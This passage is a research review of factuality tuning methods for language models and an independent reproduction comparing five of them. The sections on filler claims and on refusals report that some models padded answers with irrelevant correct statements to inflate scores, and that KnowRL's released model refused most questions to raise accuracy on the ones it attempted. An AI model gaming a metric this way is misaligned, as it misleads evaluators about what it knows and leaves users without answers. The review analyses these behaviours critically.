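To explain the transfer, Gu and colleagues suggest that a model stores topics as points in a network, with related topics close together. On this view, a hallucination happens when the model starts on one topic and slips into facts about a neighbour. A biography of Ma might pick up an award that belongs to another cellist. For topics $u$ and $v$, they suppose that the distance $D$ between them satisfies

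$$\frac{1}{D(u,v)} \propto P(\text{a slip between } u \text{ and } v)$$

Training on one topic makes such slips less likely, and because a slip can go in either direction, it should also help the neighbour.

The first prediction is that training on topics near the test topics works better than training on distant ones. Gu and colleagues turned the topics into vectors and used them to split the training set into a near group and a far group. When the vectors came from the model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.4% with the near group and 68.9% with the far group, and InternLM2-7B reached 67.4% and 65.0%. When the vectors came from a different model, the difference was only 0.2 to 1.3 points, about the same as between two random groups (0.6 and 0.8 points).

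Nearness seems to matter, and which topics are near each other appears to differ between models. But training on even the far group raised Llama-3.1 from 49.2% to 68.9%, almost 20 points, while nearness added less than five. Most of the improvement must come from something that applies to both near and far topics, such as a general change in what the model will say.

The second prediction is that tuning changes what the model knows, not just how likely it is to give each answer. Gu and colleagues sampled up to 256 responses per question and kept the highest-scoring one.

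| Responses sampled | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 47.8% | 73.4% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| Mask-DPO | 70.7% | 89.8% | 92.8% | 94.1% |

If tuning only made good answers more frequent, the untuned model should catch up as the number of samples grows, as an earlier study found it did in mathematics. Here the gap between the two models narrowed from 22.9 points to 13.1 but didn't close. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning reorganised the knowledge itself.

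The evidence is weaker than it looks because ANAH-v2 both picked the best response and graded it, and because Mask-DPO's score counts sentences without facts as correct. A model can therefore raise its best score by writing more such sentences, without knowing anything new. In the same table, the untuned model's best response out of 16 scored slightly higher than a typical response from the tuned model. A simpler reading is that the untuned model could already achieve much of what tuning did.

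### Three accounts of what tuning teaches

Tuning might teach a model to state knowledge it already has, to leave out uncertain claims, or to write in a plainer style that scores well. Each would affect the number of correct and incorrect claims differently. Before tuning, the model makes $C$ correct and $I$ incorrect claims per response.

When the model voices knowledge, it replaces $k$ wrong claims with right ones, so the correct count rises from $C$ to $C + k$ and the incorrect count falls from $I$ to $I - k$.

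If the model leaves out $m$ claims, of which a share $e$ are wrong, the number of correct claims goes from $C$ to $C - (1-e)m$ and the number of incorrect claims from $I$ to $I - em$. Neither count rises, and precision rises only if $e$ exceeds the original error rate, $I/(C+I)$. Leaving out claims at random would therefore not improve precision.

If a plainer style only changes how many claims the text splits into, the counts of correct and wrong claims change in proportion and precision stays the same. If it also leads the verifier to accept a share $f$ of the wrong claims, the counts become $C + fI$ and $(1-f)I$. Voicing knowledge changes the counts in the same way, so claim counts alone can't distinguish it from a plainer style.

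The table applies this to published counts, with rows ordered by the share of claims that were wrong before preference training. The FLAME row uses only factuality pairs, and the FactAlign row uses counts that Amatya and colleagues obtained from the released FactAlign checkpoint.

| Run | Test | Wrong before | Change in correct | Change in incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, DPO, Llama-3-8B | Biographies | 14% | +1.9 | −2.2 |
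| FactTune-FS, Llama-2-7B | Biographies | 30% | +4.9 | −3.2 |
| FactTune-MC, Llama-2-7B | Biographies | 30% | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| Yuan, DPO, Llama-3-8B | FAVA | 31% | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| FactAlign, Llama-3-8B | LongFact | 33% | +1.9 | −2.7 |
| FactTune-FS, Llama-1-7B | Biographies | 47% | +1.0 | −8.4 |
| FactTune-MC, Llama-1-7B | Biographies | 47% | −3.2 | −9.2 |
| FLAME pairs, Llama-2-70B | FAVA | 55% | −1.2 | −9.9 |
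| Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Biographies | 65% | −4.7 | −16.3 |

Where at most a third of the claims were wrong, the number of correct claims usually rose by at least about as much as the number of incorrect ones fell. Where nearly half or more were wrong, the models mostly left claims out. This makes sense because a model can replace a wrong claim with a correct one only if it has a correct one available. The exception among the stronger models is FactTune-MC, whose confidence labels favour details that the model states consistently.

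The models dropped wrong claims disproportionately. Assuming Mask-DPO's model only dropped claims, 78% of those it dropped from biographies were wrong, compared with 65% of its original claims. The corresponding figures for the FLAME pairs on FAVA are 89% and 55%. The models therefore contain some information about which claims are doubtful. Lin and colleagues also saw this pattern in individual responses, where the full FLAME model gave less detail about a little-known actress but not about a famous actor.

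These runs differ in almost everything besides the starting error rate, so the pattern is only suggestive. There is also a counterexample. The confidence-based method of Zhang and colleagues increased the number of both correct and incorrect claims in Llama-2's biographies. Longer responses would explain the additional errors, which none of the three accounts predicts.

Style clearly changes as well. In comparisons by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4 rated FactTune-FS less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of questions for Llama-1 (31 of 40) and 65.6% for Llama-2 (21 of 32). If GPT-4 had to pick one response each time, the Llama-1 result is very unlikely to be chance, but the Llama-2 result could be. Style can't fully explain FactTune's gains, because people who checked its Llama-1 responses against Wikipedia also found far fewer errors. They didn't check the Llama-2 responses, whose counts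 best fit the voicing-knowledge explanation. Style is harder to rule out as the explanation for Mask-DPO, whose gain shrinks so much when the scorer changes.

Short questions are another test of whether the gains carry over, because changes in style or omitted details can do little to raise the score. Accuracy on these questions fell in all ten of the biography-trained models that Yuan and colleagues tested, which is evidence against tuning having taught a general habit of stating what the model knows. Broader training data may do better. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports that F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 58.5%, and the model couldn't have gained there by writing less. The FLAME results on TruthfulQA are inconclusive, because two measures of overlap with reference answers moved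 in opposite directions after training on factuality pairs. Lin and colleagues think response length is the likely reason.

Factuality training seems mainly to make a model leave out uncertain claims when it has learned little about the subject. When it has learned more, the training could plausibly help it state the facts it has learned. Only the first effect has much support outside the training task, mainly from Mask-DPO's biographies and the FLAME pairs.

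### The reported reductions side by side

The table lists the main published reductions as error rates. An error rate is the percentage of unsupported claims, unless the scorer column gives a different measure. "Untuned" means the instruction-tuned model before any factuality training.

| Method and model | Baseline | Test | Scorer | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune-FS, Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-Chat | Biographies | FActScore | 25.2 | 10.5 | 58% |
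| FactTune-FS, Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-Chat | Medical | FActScore | 36.4 | 21.7 | 40% |
| FactTune-MC, Llama-2-7B | SFT | Biographies | FActScore | 29.9 | 15.4 | 48% |
| FLAME, Llama-2-70B | SFT and helpfulness DPO | Biographies | FActScore | 57.7 | 52.1 | 10% |
| FactAlign, Gemma-2B | SFT | LongFact | SAFE | 22.6 | 20.4 | 10% |
| Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Untuned | New topics | ANAH-v2 (sentences) | 50.8 | 22.5 | 56% |
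| Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Untuned | New topics | FActScore | 80.6 | 74.4 | 8% |
| SFT and offline DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Untuned | Six benchmarks | VeriScore | 55.0 | 32.2 | 41% |
| SFT and online GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Untuned | Six benchmarks | VeriScore | 55.0 | 31.9 | 42% |
| F-DPO, Qwen3-8B | Untuned | Held-out prompts | GPT-4o-mini (whole responses) | 42.4 | 8.4 | 80% |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the methods because they depend on how responses are scored. The two Mask-DPO rows describe the same model on the same questions, but the cut is 56% with one scorer and 8% with the other. F-DPO's 80% is based on the number of whole responses that a judge scored below 5 out of 10, so the rate can stay the same when a response loses half its errors, or change when it loses only one.

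The choice of test prompts matters just as much, even when the scorer has the same name. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat had a FActScore error rate of 25% on the well-known people that Tian and colleagues chose and 18% on the popular people that Yuan and colleagues chose. The 70-billion-parameter version should know more, but its error rate was 67% on the more obscure people in Lin and colleagues' test, a difference larger than any reduction in the table.

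The baselines differ too. Lin and colleagues compared FLAME with their own model trained for helpfulness, while Tian and colleagues compared FactTune-FS, which had been trained on the test format, with a general-purpose chat model. Error rates also don't measure how much correct information a model gives. Compared with Llama-2-Chat, FactTune-FS made 10% fewer correct claims per biography but 30% more per medical answer.

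## Whether the reported gains hold up in independent repetition

Nearly all the gains reported so far come from developers who chose their own models, test prompts and scorers. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. They rebuilt each method in its original setup, then used all five to train the same model and compared the results on one benchmark. No method fully matched its published results, and on the benchmark none improved substantially on the same model without this training.

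### Five methods in their own setups

Of the five methods, FLAME and FactAlign train offline, using DPO and KTO respectively. The other three use reinforcement learning. KnowRL trains a reasoning model with GRPO and rewards an answer's format, its correctness and the factual support for its reasoning. The online method of Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, uses a score that combines precision, detail and a judge's verdict. *FAITH*, by Dong, Wu and colleagues, estimates whether the model knows an answer, adds that estimate to the prompt and trains with PPO.

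| Result, in points unless noted | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3-8B model, F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained Gemma-2B, F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
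| FactGRPO, biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH, precision gain from PPO | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these rows are fairer tests than others. The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and the FactAlign retraining left out part of the data. The KnowRL row shows higher accuracy, but the released model reached it by refusing most questions.

Missing code and inconsistent settings made replication harder. Lin and colleagues released no code for FLAME. KnowRL's released settings include a learning rate ten times the one in its paper, and every model trained at that rate ended up refusing almost everything.

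### FLAME retrained

Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at its original size, on Llama-2-70B. They had to replace both reward models, which Lin and colleagues had not released, and the AlpacaEval judge, which OpenAI had retired. Each cell gives the published figure, then the one from the repetition. The first three columns are FActScores.

| Training | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
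|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 / 53.9 | 38.6 / 44.3 | 54.4 / 54.7 | 27.1% / 26.1% |
| + helpfulness DPO | 42.3 / 51.6 | 41.6 / 43.7 | 52.9 / 51.5 | 50.0% / 50.0% |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5 / 54.6 | 41.4 / 45.5 | 54.2 / 54.2 | 29.1% / 19.3% |
| Full FLAME | 47.9 / 54.2 | 48.7 / 46.2 | 58.9 / 50.9 | 51.2% / 37.7% |

Ordinary helpfulness training lowered scores on biographies by 2.3 points in the repetition, close to the 2.4-point drop in the original. This supports the observation that motivated FLAME.

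In the repetition, FLAME's advantage over ordinary SFT shrank by more than half, from 5.6 points to 2.6 on biographies and from 7.1 to 2.5 on Alpaca Fact, and it disappeared on FAVA. Amatya and colleagues count the biography result as reproduced because FLAME scored 54.2, above the published 47.9. But ordinary SFT also scored 9.2 points above its published figure, so the higher score probably has little to do with FLAME's method, and the gap between the two methods is the better comparison.

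Most of the remaining advantage came from the DPO stage. FLAME's SFT beat ordinary SFT by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.8 in the original, while FLAME's DPO lowered the biography score by 0.4 points instead of 2.3. The full recipe scored 0.3 points above ordinary SFT.

FLAME's win rate of 37.7% in the repetition contradicts the claim by Lin and colleagues that it maintains the ability to follow instructions. Correcting for length raises the rate only to 38.6%. With 805 test instructions, chance variation in the prompts can't explain a shortfall of 12 points, but a difference in training might. FLAME's rebuilt SFT model was already 6.8 points behind ordinary SFT before DPO began, whereas the original was slightly ahead. Lin and colleagues had included examples of judging responses in their SFT data, but the rebuilt set for FLAME contained only the 3,200 instructions. The substituted reward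 models may also have contributed, and one training run isn't enough to separate these causes.

### FactAlign's released model and a retrained one

Amatya and colleagues could test FactAlign with the version of Llama-3-8B that its developers released. They used 190 LongFact prompts to compare it with the model it started from.

| | Llama-3-8B | FactAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 46.0 | 45.2 |
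| Supported | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Unsupported | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Precision | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| F1@100 | 41.5 | 44.1 |

The 2.68-point gain in F1@100 has a confidence interval of 1.28 to 4.15, so it is unlikely to be chance. Replacing web search with a Wikipedia index gave a similar gain of 3.13 points. Errors fell by 19% without the responses getting longer, which makes this the study's clearest confirmation of a published factuality gain.

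The gain is still well below the 7.3 points that Huang and Chen reported, though the two tests differed in prompts and response lengths. In the original test, Llama-3-8B made about 121 claims per response. A response with only 46 claims would have an F1@100 of 63 even if it contained no errors. Amatya and colleagues also used prompts regenerated in 2026, which shifted scores for an identical model by about 19 points.

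Amatya and colleagues evaluated one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, and its scores differed by 1.5 points. Scoring noise this large could affect the comparison, so they scored the two models together, with the same judge and the same state of the search system.

In their own training run, they trained Gemma-2B for three rounds without the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in, and F1@100 fell from 42.8 to 40.1. Huang and Chen had already found that leaving out this data removes the gain. The Hugging Face page for the released model, *FactAlign-LLaMA-3-8B*, lists a dataset called kto-mix-14k alongside the factuality data, which appears to be the general preference data.

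Both runs failed, but in different ways. Huang and Chen's ablation lost 0.4 points in its only round, while the rebuilt model lost 6.2 points in its first round and then partly recovered. Huang and Chen attributed their loss to overfitting and repetitive text. But in the rebuilt model, the share of responses that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. Its responses made more claims per hundred words, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. The retraining confirms that the general data matters, but it doesn't show that the complete recipe fails.

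### One model and one benchmark

For the direct comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They then used VeriScore to score the answers to 490 biography prompts and 248 Alpaca Fact prompts.

The table also gives filtered scores, which count a supported claim only if a language model classifies it as relevant to the prompt. $K$ is 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca Fact. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the untrained model in precision or F1@K.

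| Biographies | Supported claims | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 0.281† | 0.237† | 0.291† |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342† |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372† | 0.036† |

| Alpaca Fact | Supported claims | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@19 |
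|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.9 | 0.618 | 0.491 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 18.2 | 0.621 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 18.1 | 0.598 | 0.484 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 20.8 | 0.582 | 0.471 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 17.6 | 0.624 | 0.471 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.1 | 0.101† | 0.097† | 0.012† |

Only two of the significant differences are improvements. One is FAITH's filtered precision on biographies, which rose because the biographies contain almost no claims that could be wrong. FAITH's SFT stage trains the model to imitate the short reference answers of question-answering datasets, and this cut the average biography from 274 words to 3.

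The other is FactGRPO's filtered F1@20 on biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. This gain is statistically significant but tiny, and it is not significant when $K$ is 23 instead of 20. Without the relevance filter, FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.383 compared with 0.370, a difference that was not significant.

Neither offline method improved on the untrained model. FLAME's recall was significantly lower on both sets of prompts. FactAlign's was lower on Alpaca Fact, where its unfiltered F1@19 also fell significantly, from 0.615 to 0.586.

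FLAME's biographies had on average 2.7 fewer unsupported claims and 1.4 fewer supported ones than the untrained model's. Precision across all claims pooled together was therefore 45% for FLAME and 43% for the untrained model, although FLAME's average precision per response was slightly lower.

When the models answered TruthfulQA in their own words, FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL stayed within two percentage points of the untrained model's 41.6% accuracy. FactGRPO fell to 23.1% and FAITH to 17.0%. Training had changed how both models format their answers, which probably explains much of the drop.

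### Higher scores without more truth

VeriScore gives filler claims the same credit as any others. If a model's biography of Yo-Yo Ma makes ten claims, five of them supported, and the model then adds ten correct statements about how luthiers build cellos, the share of supported claims rises from 50% to 75%.

| | Original | With ten facts about cellos |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims about Ma | 5 | 5 |
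| Unsupported claims about Ma | 5 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $S/(1+T)$ | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| F1@20 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Filtered precision | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Every unfiltered score rises sharply, but the reader learns nothing more about Ma and sees the same five errors. The example calculates filtered precision by including filler claims in the total but not counting them as supported, so filler lowers the filtered score. This interpretation of the metric best fits the published averages.

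Real responses contain the same kind of padding. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, a FactGRPO model had little information and described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead. That response's $S/(1+T)$ was 0.67. When asked about Alexandre Hohagen, the model explained the origins of his first name and surname, and the response scored 0.75. Near-duplicate statements also count separately, so a FactAlign biography got credit twice for calling Jessie Mae Brown Beavers a community leader.

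For each method that produced long biographies, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies contained filler claims. Filtering out claims judged irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca Fact. These drops are upper limits, because in a human audit the two annotators' shared judgments confirmed 99% of the claims the filter kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. The real effect may be little more than half as large.

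Amatya and colleagues interpret the FactGRPO results as reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to exploit its score. They found filler in 36% of its biographies, and its average reward rose with the number of filler claims. The score can certainly be exploited this way, but the evidence that training taught the model to do so is weak. The 36% is at the bottom of the range for the methods that wrote at length. Filtering removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from FactGRPO's biographies and 1.4 from the untrained model's. FactGRPO lost more claims than the untrained model only on Alpaca Fact, 4.4 compared with 4.0. Chen and colleagues' own early experiment, in which a model padded a biography with immigration law, is better evidence that longer training can produce this behaviour.

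### How much the choice of K matters

Because $K$ depends on which models are in the pool, Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies from an earlier round using the $K$ values from five different pools. The table shows the resulting F1@K.

| | $K=5$ | $K=14$ | $K=20$ | $K=23$ | $K=29$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.357 | 0.331 |
| FLAME | 0.435 | 0.394 | 0.367 | 0.353 | 0.326 |
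| FactAlign | 0.427 | 0.384 | 0.357 | 0.342 | 0.315 |
| FactGRPO | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.382 | 0.347 |
| FAITH | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score varies with $K$ by far more than it differs from the score of any other model that writes at length, so scores from studies with different values of $K$ are not comparable. Comparisons within one study depend less on $K$. FLAME stays between 0.004 and 0.007 below the untrained model for every value in the table, and FactAlign stays about 0.015 below it. Changing $K$ could make a small, significant gain insignificant, as it did for FactGRPO, but it doesn't explain why the two offline methods failed to improve.

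Other parts of the scoring are also unstable. Two runs of the claim extractor gave identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. Scores depend on the source of evidence, and using a different judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades.

### Refusals that raise accuracy

A model can also raise its accuracy on the questions it attempts by attempting fewer of them. The effect is clear on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The counts below follow from the published rates on 1,000 questions.

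| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 812 | 34 | 154 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 851 | 32 | 117 | 21.5% |
| FactAlign | 813 | 32 | 155 | 17.1% |
| KnowRL | 822 | 32 | 146 | 18.0% |
| FactGRPO | 414 | 52 | 534 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 0 | 49 | 951 | 4.9% |

FLAME answered two fewer questions correctly but gave 37 fewer wrong answers, so its accuracy on attempted questions rose by more than three points. It hadn't gained knowledge, though a user who dislikes errors might reasonably prefer it. The extra refusals came from the SFT stage, since the model declined 860 questions before DPO and 851 afterwards.

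Amatya and colleagues report the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. FactGRPO scores highest on this measure, even though it gave 18 more right answers and 380 more wrong ones than the untrained model.

The released KnowRL model is a more extreme case. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its starting model attempted 449 and got 9 right, while the KnowRL model attempted 35 and got 2 right. The published metric, accuracy on attempted questions, rose from 2.0% to 5.7% even though the number of correct answers fell.

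KnowRL's reward helps explain this behaviour. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal earns 1. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, an attempt has an expected value of

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

which is greater than 1 only if $p$ exceeds 2/3. On questions as hard as SimpleQA's, refusing is nearly always the better choice under this part of the reward. Whether a run learns to refuse also depends on its settings. With KnowRL's initial SFT stage and the learning rate from its paper, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2% during training.

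### How far the limits weaken the result

The benchmark had enough test prompts to detect a change of 1.7 points in F1@20, so a shortage of prompts doesn't explain the lack of improvement. Chen and colleagues had reported a 21-point gain in biography precision on the same starting model, and a gain anywhere near that size would have been obvious.

Weak or altered training is a more serious possibility. FactGRPO's 400 steps barely raised its reward, which averaged 0.704 in the first 80 steps and 0.718 in the last 80. The original method updated all the model's weights, while the repetition trained only LoRA adapters. This run is therefore weak evidence of what the full method can do.

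FLAME's central idea is to train the model on its own answers to factual questions during SFT, but for the shared benchmark, Amatya and colleagues reused answers from Llama-2-70B to train Llama-3.1-8B. Precision on Alpaca Fact fell from 61.8% for the untrained model to 59.4% after SFT, then rose to 62.1% after DPO. These changes weren't significant, but they fit the idea that unsuitable SFT data cancelled out a small benefit from DPO.

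Another check suggests that the training was ineffective. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, adjusted for length. FLAME's factuality reward was higher for the untrained model's answers than for the FLAME-trained model's. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour format, length or brevity over truth. This is convincing for FAITH, whose training produced three-word biographies. But the FLAME run failed to raise its own reward, so it can't show whether a higher reward would have made the answers more factual.

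The starting model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's preference training. Lin and colleagues measured FLAME's gains against their own standard pipeline, so their results don't show that FLAME would improve a chat model that has already had such training. FactAlign did report a gain of that kind, and its released model supports the finding.

Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once. Their significance tests allow for variation between prompts but not between training runs, so another run could produce a small gain or loss. They also used a single 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 and only English prompts.

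None of these limits undermine the findings on measurement, which depend on how a scorer treats a given text, not on how well anyone trained the model. They also don't undermine the practical warning that a developer who trains a small adapter on an already tuned 8B model, with a limited budget, should not expect the published gains. The study gives much weaker support for the broader conclusion that offline and online training perform alike, because its main online run for long answers was so short. It also doesn't show that factuality tuning fails when developers carry it out in full.

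### Replies and other outside tests

Amatya and colleagues contacted the developers of all five methods, but when they wrote the paper, only the FAITH team had replied. That team confirmed that it had lost one configuration file and supplied missing data for the method's final stage, which checks answers against retrieved text, but the data arrived too late for the experiments. No rebuttal has been published, but the study is too recent for that to be much evidence in its favor.

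Researchers also provide a kind of independent test when they rebuild an older method as a baseline for their own. Chen, Asai and colleagues rebuilt both offline DPO and online training on VeriScore, and both made Qwen3-8B hallucinate less on long answers. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to exaggerate the baselines' performance. This is evidence that the basic approach can work on a newer model, although the rebuilt online method also greatly reduced helpfulness.

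Rebuilt versions of FactTune gave mixed results. Gu and colleagues found a clear gain on biographies, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no gain on Llama-1.

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar pattern in decoding-time methods, which change how a model selects words without retraining its main weights. Earlier studies had reported gains of 10 to 30 points on TruthfulQA, mostly on models with little or no instruction tuning. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small trained adapter gained 7.5 points under loose test conditions, but under strict ones it scored 2.0 points (not significantly) below ordinary decoding. All seven versions of DoLa, the method that Tian and colleagues combined with FactTune-FS, also scored below ordinary decoding.

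The result also depended heavily on the judge. The same adapter was 1 point ahead with one judge, 3 points behind with that judge and a different prompt, and 21 points behind with another judge. Sun attributes much of the original gain to overlap between training and test questions, but a second experiment with about the same overlap produced a loss of 1.5 points, so that explanation remains uncertain.
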